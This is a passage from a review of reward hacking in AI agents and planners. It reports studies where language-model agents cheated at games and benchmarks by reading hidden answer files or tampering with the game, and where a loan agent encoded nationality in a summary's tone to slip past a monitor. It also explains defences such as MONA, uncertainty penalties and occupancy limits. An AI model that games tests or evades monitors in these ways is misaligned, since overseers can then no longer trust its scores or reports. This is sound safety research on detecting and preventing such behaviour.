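In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in the series. They often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again.

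Memory is a simpler explanation for the hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive". Once an agent has found the answer file, it can use what it remembers to find the file in the next game and predict the gain. The agent first found the file by exploring, and prediction could help only after that. This fits the earlier point that a planner's world model helps little with exploits involving something it has never encountered.

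Roth and colleagues hid the solution at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Hacking became much less common as the file became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location, and never at any other level. Their apparent honesty at the harder levels is therefore weak evidence of how they would act if they knew about an exploit. However, a model might reasonably assume it was allowed to read a file mentioned in its prompt.

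The same doubt applies to much of this benchmark. The standard prompts told the agents about the files but didn't forbid reading them, so an agent might have opened one out of curiosity. Some of the recorded reasoning is harder to explain that way. For example, while playing Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves".

Agents may also try to find out how they are being scored in an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that this seemed to be the main aim of agents involved in a serious security incident.

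### What honest play costs

Gerson and Aditya tested whether models weigh a known exploit against the alternatives. The models played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against an opponent too strong to beat in honest play. A win scored 10 points, and a loss or draw scored −1. The model could tamper with the game or buy hints that gave it the best next move.

The researchers told the model to read the game's code first so that it had a chance to notice the exploit. It also played a practice game, which it lost. The researchers then varied the price of a hint and did 20 runs at each price.

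If one hint is enough to win and it deducts 1 point, an honest win is worth 9 points, almost as much as the 10 for cheating. An honest win is worth 3 points if the hint deducts 7, and −1, the same as losing, if it deducts 11. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more as the deduction increased, and they almost never took a hint when it deducted 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat at any given deduction, and GPT-5 the least.

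This looks like an agent comparing the predicted results of its options, as a planner does. But a planner that maximised only points would have cheated every time, because cheating always earned the most. Something else led the models to give up a few points to avoid cheating, perhaps a learned reluctance to cheat or an expectation that the user would object. Gerson and Aditya do not claim to have shown what reasoning produced these choices.

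Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, often bought hints even at 11 points. They cheated less there than a points-maximiser would have, apparently because they hadn't worked out that the hint was useless. So for these models, better foresight could well lead to more cheating.

Other results are harder to explain as the models weighing advantages and disadvantages. Losing the practice game, rather than winning it, made o3 and GPT-5 more likely to buy hints and to cheat. This effect mostly disappeared when the researchers only told o3 that it had lost, although that gave it nearly the same information about the opponent.

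The researchers also reran some of o3's games from just before and just after particular actions, to measure how each action changed the outcome. In the runs where o3 went on to cheat, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed, so o3 learned nothing from it about how the opponent played, yet it made cheating more likely. It may have ruled out an honest plan, or started o3 looking for ways around the game. This evidence comes from only four of o3's games, and the researchers found no similar pattern in GPT-5.

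The difficulty of the honest route matters in larger benchmarks too. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, so that the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Roth and colleagues generally found more hacking when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi.

Thaman also linked the tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and the exploit rate jumped at the fifth step. That was the first step where the agents could not check their own work, because the grader used hidden data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest answer will pass has more reason to choose a submission it expects the grader to accept.

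### Results from newer models

Most of these models are no longer the most capable available. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracks several generations of models on tests of programming and other computer work. In one set of 104 tasks, the share of tasks with at least one violation rose from 1.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Pan and colleagues often found the same pattern when they made model-free agents more capable.

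The trend then reversed with the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with rates falling most sharply on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, however, Fable 5.1 had a rate of 2.99 per cent, compared with 1.49 per cent for its predecessor, though these figures would correspond to just two tasks and one task out of 67.

The runs weren't fully comparable, because some agents may have been able to find the solution on the internet or in a project's version history, while others could not. This difference in access may explain some of the rise and fall. If the fall is real, a loss of foresight is an unlikely cause, since the newer models are generally more capable. Their developers may have trained them not to use exploits.

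In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), whether agents hacked depended mainly on the task. No agent hacked the competition mathematics problems, while reviewers flagged most runs on a function-calling test for hacking. Models also differed in how they hacked. In three of the four cases involving GPT models, the agent trained a system several times with different random seeds and kept the run with the best test score. This is the best-of-N selection effect described earlier, and an agent can use it without predicting which run will score best. The analysis covers only 36 cases from six models.

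*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compares eight coding models on 20 tasks and again finds that more models tend to attempt hacks on harder tasks. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline and concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. One pattern that its detector flagged in every model was more plausibly ordinary engineering than hacking.

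None of these newer comparisons varies how much a single model reasons. To separate the effect of reasoning on a model's willingness to cheat from its effect on the model's ability to cheat, researchers could tell the model about an exploit, confirm that it can carry the exploit out, and then change only its reasoning effort. The honest solution would also have to be equally difficult at every level of effort, because extra reasoning could otherwise reduce cheating just by making the honest solution easier.

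## Design choices that limit what a planner exploits

In the ceiling-camera example, the cleaning robot covered the lens when its effective horizon was longer than about 23 steps and cleaned the floor when it was shorter. Its simulator and reward were the same in both cases. This suggests a counterargument to Parmar's claim. Perhaps planners fail because designers let them search too far, rely too heavily on their predictions, or carry out plans nobody has checked, rather than because they can predict consequences.

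Current-reward optimisation changes which reward function scores a plan. Designers can also keep the reward function and restrict the planner in other ways.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The simplest restriction is a short planning horizon, which limits both how far the simulator's errors compound (as in the safe-horizon formula) and how much a long exploit is worth to the planner. But a robot that looks only one step ahead won't fetch a mop, because fetching it doesn't clean anything by itself.

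Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that the agent should get its foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training tries to maximise only

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. Rewards from later steps don't count. An overseer who understands mops gives a high rᴬ for fetching one, so the robot learns to do it. The same overseer sees no use in carrying tape and a photograph to the cupboard, so the first steps towards covering the lens earn nothing. The overseer needn't have thought about the camera at all.

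MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the exploit requires at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments that each contain such an exploit.

| Environment | The exploit | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes them | High measured score, poor score on hidden tests | Lower measured score, better score on hidden tests |
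| Loan applications | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it to decide | Scored higher than an agent could without knowing nationality | About the best possible score without nationality |
| Camera Dropbox, a gridworld | Block a camera, then push two boxes into a hole | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |

The agent in the first two environments was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

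In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the application with the gloomy summary. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

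These experiments can't show how often such exploits would arise in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to contain them. In the programming task, they also told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

Camera Dropbox is the most relevant to planning because its agents were in effect planners with a perfect simulator. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agents' policies by *value iteration*, which works backwards from future rewards using the environment's own rules. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so a second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that looks far enough ahead and has time to finish always scores more by using the exploit.

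With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The experiment kept the simulator and the flawed reward the same while changing the horizon, a direct test that most studies of search depth lack, and looking further ahead led to more hacking. It was a small test, though, with one gridworld and one built-in exploit, and the relationship isn't guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues construct another environment in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

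MONA can reduce performance, but by less than one might expect. If rᴬ is the return that a human expert would get from the next state onwards, the agent picks the first step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as the expert. However, it can't learn a very good plan if its overseer doesn't recognise the plan's value. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, and propose it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

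The exploit can return if a planner's designers automate the approval with a world model, simulating what follows each step and approving the steps that turn out well. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the agent's summary earned approval according to the result. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen copy's decision. If the simulator is perfect and the agent itself finishes the task in it, the agent's incentives are much the same as under ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer rather than whether it led to a high score.

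Training a model to imitate the overseer would also save effort. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this with simple classifiers.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, covering about a million training steps. Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, and most runs used a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

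MONA removes the reason for training to reinforce the steps that set up an exploit, but not the agent's ability to find one. The agent could still use a multi-step exploit for some other reason, or cheat in a single step, for instance by writing code that just lists the expected answers. It also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. MONA restricts only training, so designers who add a search when the agent acts would have to restrict that search too.

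### Penalising plans the simulator is unsure about

A short horizon doesn't prevent the error involving the missing cupboard, which is only one move away. The usual remedy for such errors is to make the planner avoid states where its world model is likely to be wrong.

One way to find those places is to train an *ensemble*, a group of world models that learn from similar data but start with different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. Suppose nine of the cleaning robot's ten models omit the cupboard. The moves "up, up" score 9 in those nine models and 0 in the tenth, where the robot doesn't move. The planner subtracts the standard deviation of the ten scores from their average.

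| Plan | Average score | Standard deviation | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Right, up, up, left | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |

The penalty makes the robot go round the cupboard, which it would otherwise drive into. But if all ten models omit the cupboard, the plan "up, up" scores 9 with no penalty. The penalty depends on disagreement between the models, and models trained on the same recordings can easily make the same mistake.

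*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of work available up to September 2026, covers the main methods of this kind. Two influential methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, were designed for agents that learn from fixed recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward for uncertain simulated experience, and MOReL makes the world model pessimistic about uncertain transitions. The survey also describes a later method, COMBO, whose developers found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance.

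Among more recent methods, COPlanner penalises uncertainty over several simulated steps but explores optimistically in the real environment. ActSafe estimates pessimistically which policies are safe and picks informative experiments from among them. SafeDreamer's world model predicts safety costs separately from reward, so that a high reward needn't outweigh a likely collision. The survey recommends that a system respond to high uncertainty by observing again, shortening its planning horizon or switching to a fallback controller. It also recommends separating ignorance, which more data can reduce, from randomness in the environment.

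There is less evidence that these methods improve safety than that they improve performance. According to the survey, the results for MOPO, MOReL and COPlanner measure task performance, which doesn't by itself establish physical safety. It also reports that few experiments measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen using that confidence.

Researchers need both measurements because of the selection effect. Suppose a world model gives accurate confidence estimates for 95 per cent of plans and is badly overconfident about the rest. Among 10,000 plans, 500 would have misleading estimates, and a planner looking for a high score with low uncertainty may well choose one of them. A model can also be uncertain about the wrong things. The survey's example is an uncertainty estimate that rises whenever a scene looks unusual but stays low when the model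 gets a braking distance wrong.

The uncertainty penalty makes the planner reject some good plans, and it can also stop the planner from collecting the data that would make the model less uncertain. COPlanner tries to avoid the second problem by avoiding uncertain states in simulation and seeking them out in the real environment, which is reasonable only where real mistakes do little harm.

An uncertainty penalty also does little to stop a planner from exploiting a wrong reward. The robot that spills its dirt can predict the result exactly, so the penalty doesn't deter it. The penalty might discourage the robot from covering its camera for the first time, because it has no experience of a covered lens, but covering the lens once by accident would supply that experience.

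### Staying close to a trusted policy

When the reward is wrong, designers can limit how far the agent moves from behaviour they already accept. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking by comparing an agent with a base policy, proposes limiting this distance using the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

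*Correlated Proxies* penalises the difference between the occupancy measures of the new policy π and the base policy π₀. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²,

where J(π) is the proxy return per step and χ² is a measure of difference that grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a later paper that builds on this method, gives the strength of the penalty as

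λ = σ√(1 − r²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines r as the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and σ as the spread of the proxy reward under that policy. With a perfect proxy, r is 1 and there is no penalty.

Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 point per step for cleaning any dirt, but its designers value only cleaning dirt it didn't spill. Its base policy accidentally spills dirt 1 per cent of the time, so r is about 0.98 and λ is about 0.1.

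| Policy | Driving | Cleaning real dirt | Cleaning spilled dirt | Proxy return | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Less driving | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Constant spilling | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Constant spilling has the highest proxy return but the lowest score. The penalty is so large because the robot used to spend only 1 per cent of its time spilling.

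This works because we can split the proxy reward into a part that tracks the true reward and a part that doesn't. A policy can gain from the second part only by spending its time differently from the base policy, and the penalty is the most it could gain that way. If its score after the penalty is still higher than the base policy's, some of the improvement must be in the true reward. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent found its policy, so it covers a planner as well as a model-free agent.

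A more common method compares the two policies' action probabilities instead. This can miss large differences in behaviour, because one unusual action may take the agent somewhere it has never been and keep it there for the rest of its time. *Correlated Proxies* compared both methods in environments that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. Penalising differences in occupancy gave higher true reward in all of them. In some environments, it was hard to choose a penalty on differences in action probabilities that prevented hacking and still let the agent improve much on the base policy.

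However, the penalty discourages novel behaviour whether it is good or bad. If the robot could stop most of the mud by putting a mat at the door, but its base policy almost never touched the mat, the penalty would discourage using the mat as strongly as spilling. Designers also can't calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward. If they overestimate it, the penalty is too weak for the guarantee to hold.

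Farquhar and colleagues criticise the action-based method on similar grounds. They note that the distance between two policies isn't directly related to how dangerous the new one is, and that developers will struggle to choose the right strength if they can't detect the hacking they want to prevent. The occupancy method partly addresses this by deriving the strength from r, but developers still have to estimate r.

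Some planners already stay close to a policy for other reasons. MuZero's usual search does, and this limits the damage from errors in its value function. Staying close to the policy won't prevent reward hacking, though, if the policy has already learned to hack.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A decision-time planner predicts where its actions lead before it takes them, so someone could inspect the prediction and stop the agent. This might catch a wrong goal as well as a wrong reward. If the robot's plan ends in an empty corner while the stain is by the door, its designers can see the problem before the robot moves. Regret-based training is meant to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

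In 2020, Reddy and colleagues proposed having people rate hypothetical behaviour generated with a model, and training a reward model on the ratings. In principle, this lets the reward model learn about a dangerous situation without the agent entering it. They tested the method only with simulated users.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how much an agent's plan helps predict its future actions. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban: MuZero; Thinker, another planner; DRC, which learns to plan internally; and IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. They then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

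For MuZero, the network was right 40 per cent of the time when it was given only the current position and action, and 87 per cent of the time when it was also given the simulated future that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans improved the network's accuracy about as much, but the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

So explicit planning made the agents easier to predict, an advantage that Parmar's claim leaves out. But the advantage shrinks if the designers have a good simulator of their own, because they can use it to predict model-free agents too. When Chung and colleagues ran two model-free agents, DRC and IMPALA, for five steps in a separate world model, their network predicted these agents even better than it had predicted the planners.

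One objection is that a plan is informative only if the simulator is accurate and people can read its predicted states. Chung and colleagues tested the accuracy requirement by making prediction harder in three separate ways: shrinking the world model, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, and displaying the agent's position incorrectly.

When the models were degraded, predictions of the planners' actions generally suffered less than predictions made by simulating the other agents. The researchers suggest that a planner can follow a plan even when the simulator gets the details wrong. The results were mixed when the network had to predict whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five moves. One degraded model left out the blue tile and showed the agent pushing a box through a wall.

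The objection is therefore stronger for the consequences a planner predicts than for the actions it plans. A planner with a bad simulator may reliably show its designers that it's about to press "up", but also show them a clean floor when the action will really cause a collision with the cupboard. Knowing the next action is still useful if people can work out what it will really do, but for that they need a second, better simulator or a lot of experience.

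The experiment made the planner easier to read than it would normally be. The usual MuZero predicts only rewards, values and policies, so it produces no images to inspect. Chung and colleagues gave theirs a world model that was also trained to predict the appearance of the board, and found that this didn't harm its play. That is encouraging, but a Sokoban board is much easier to predict than the view from a car. The reader was also a neural network trained on up to 50,000 examples, rather than a person.

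*Towards Safe World Models* notes that how easily a world model can be inspected depends on its design. Compact internal states may hide information about a hazard, and predicted video can look realistic but get the physics wrong. Models that represent objects and their positions are easier to check, but can miss rare or hidden objects. If the cleaning robot's world model predicts only what the ceiling camera will show, an inspector might approve a plan to cover the lens because the plan ends with a picture of a clean floor.

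Inspection also takes time and causes false alarms. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful plans but also 5 per cent of harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 56 would be real, and people might start to ignore the alarms. Training the agent to avoid alarms would be risky because it could learn to evade the monitor, as the loan agent did when it learned to convey nationality in a form its monitor didn't catch.

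### Using several defences together

These designs address different faults, so using several of them makes sense. For example, an uncertainty penalty could keep the robot away from the cupboard, while a limit on occupancy stops it from spilling dirt.

The benefit of combining defences depends on whether they fail on the same plans. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same camera and miss the same plans, the second check adds nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* warns about such shared failures and recommends that the system that can stop an action use sensors and models at least partly separate from the planner's. This may be hard to arrange for a robot with one camera and one large neural network.

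An updated world model may make different mistakes from the old one, so an uncertainty threshold that worked before may now be wrong. A change in how the model represents states could also make a plan-reading network useless. The survey recommends repeating the safety tests after each update and keeping an older version to return to, but it found that existing benchmarks rarely test a series of updates.

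There is also no standard test of whether these defences make a planner reject dangerous plans. The survey proposes comparing the planner's ranking of candidate plans with an independent judgement of each one, and checking whether any of them was safe. The second check matters because none of the penalties can help if every plan the search generates is unsafe. A planner that finds no acceptable plan also needs a safe fallback, and stopping may not be safe for a car in fast traffic.
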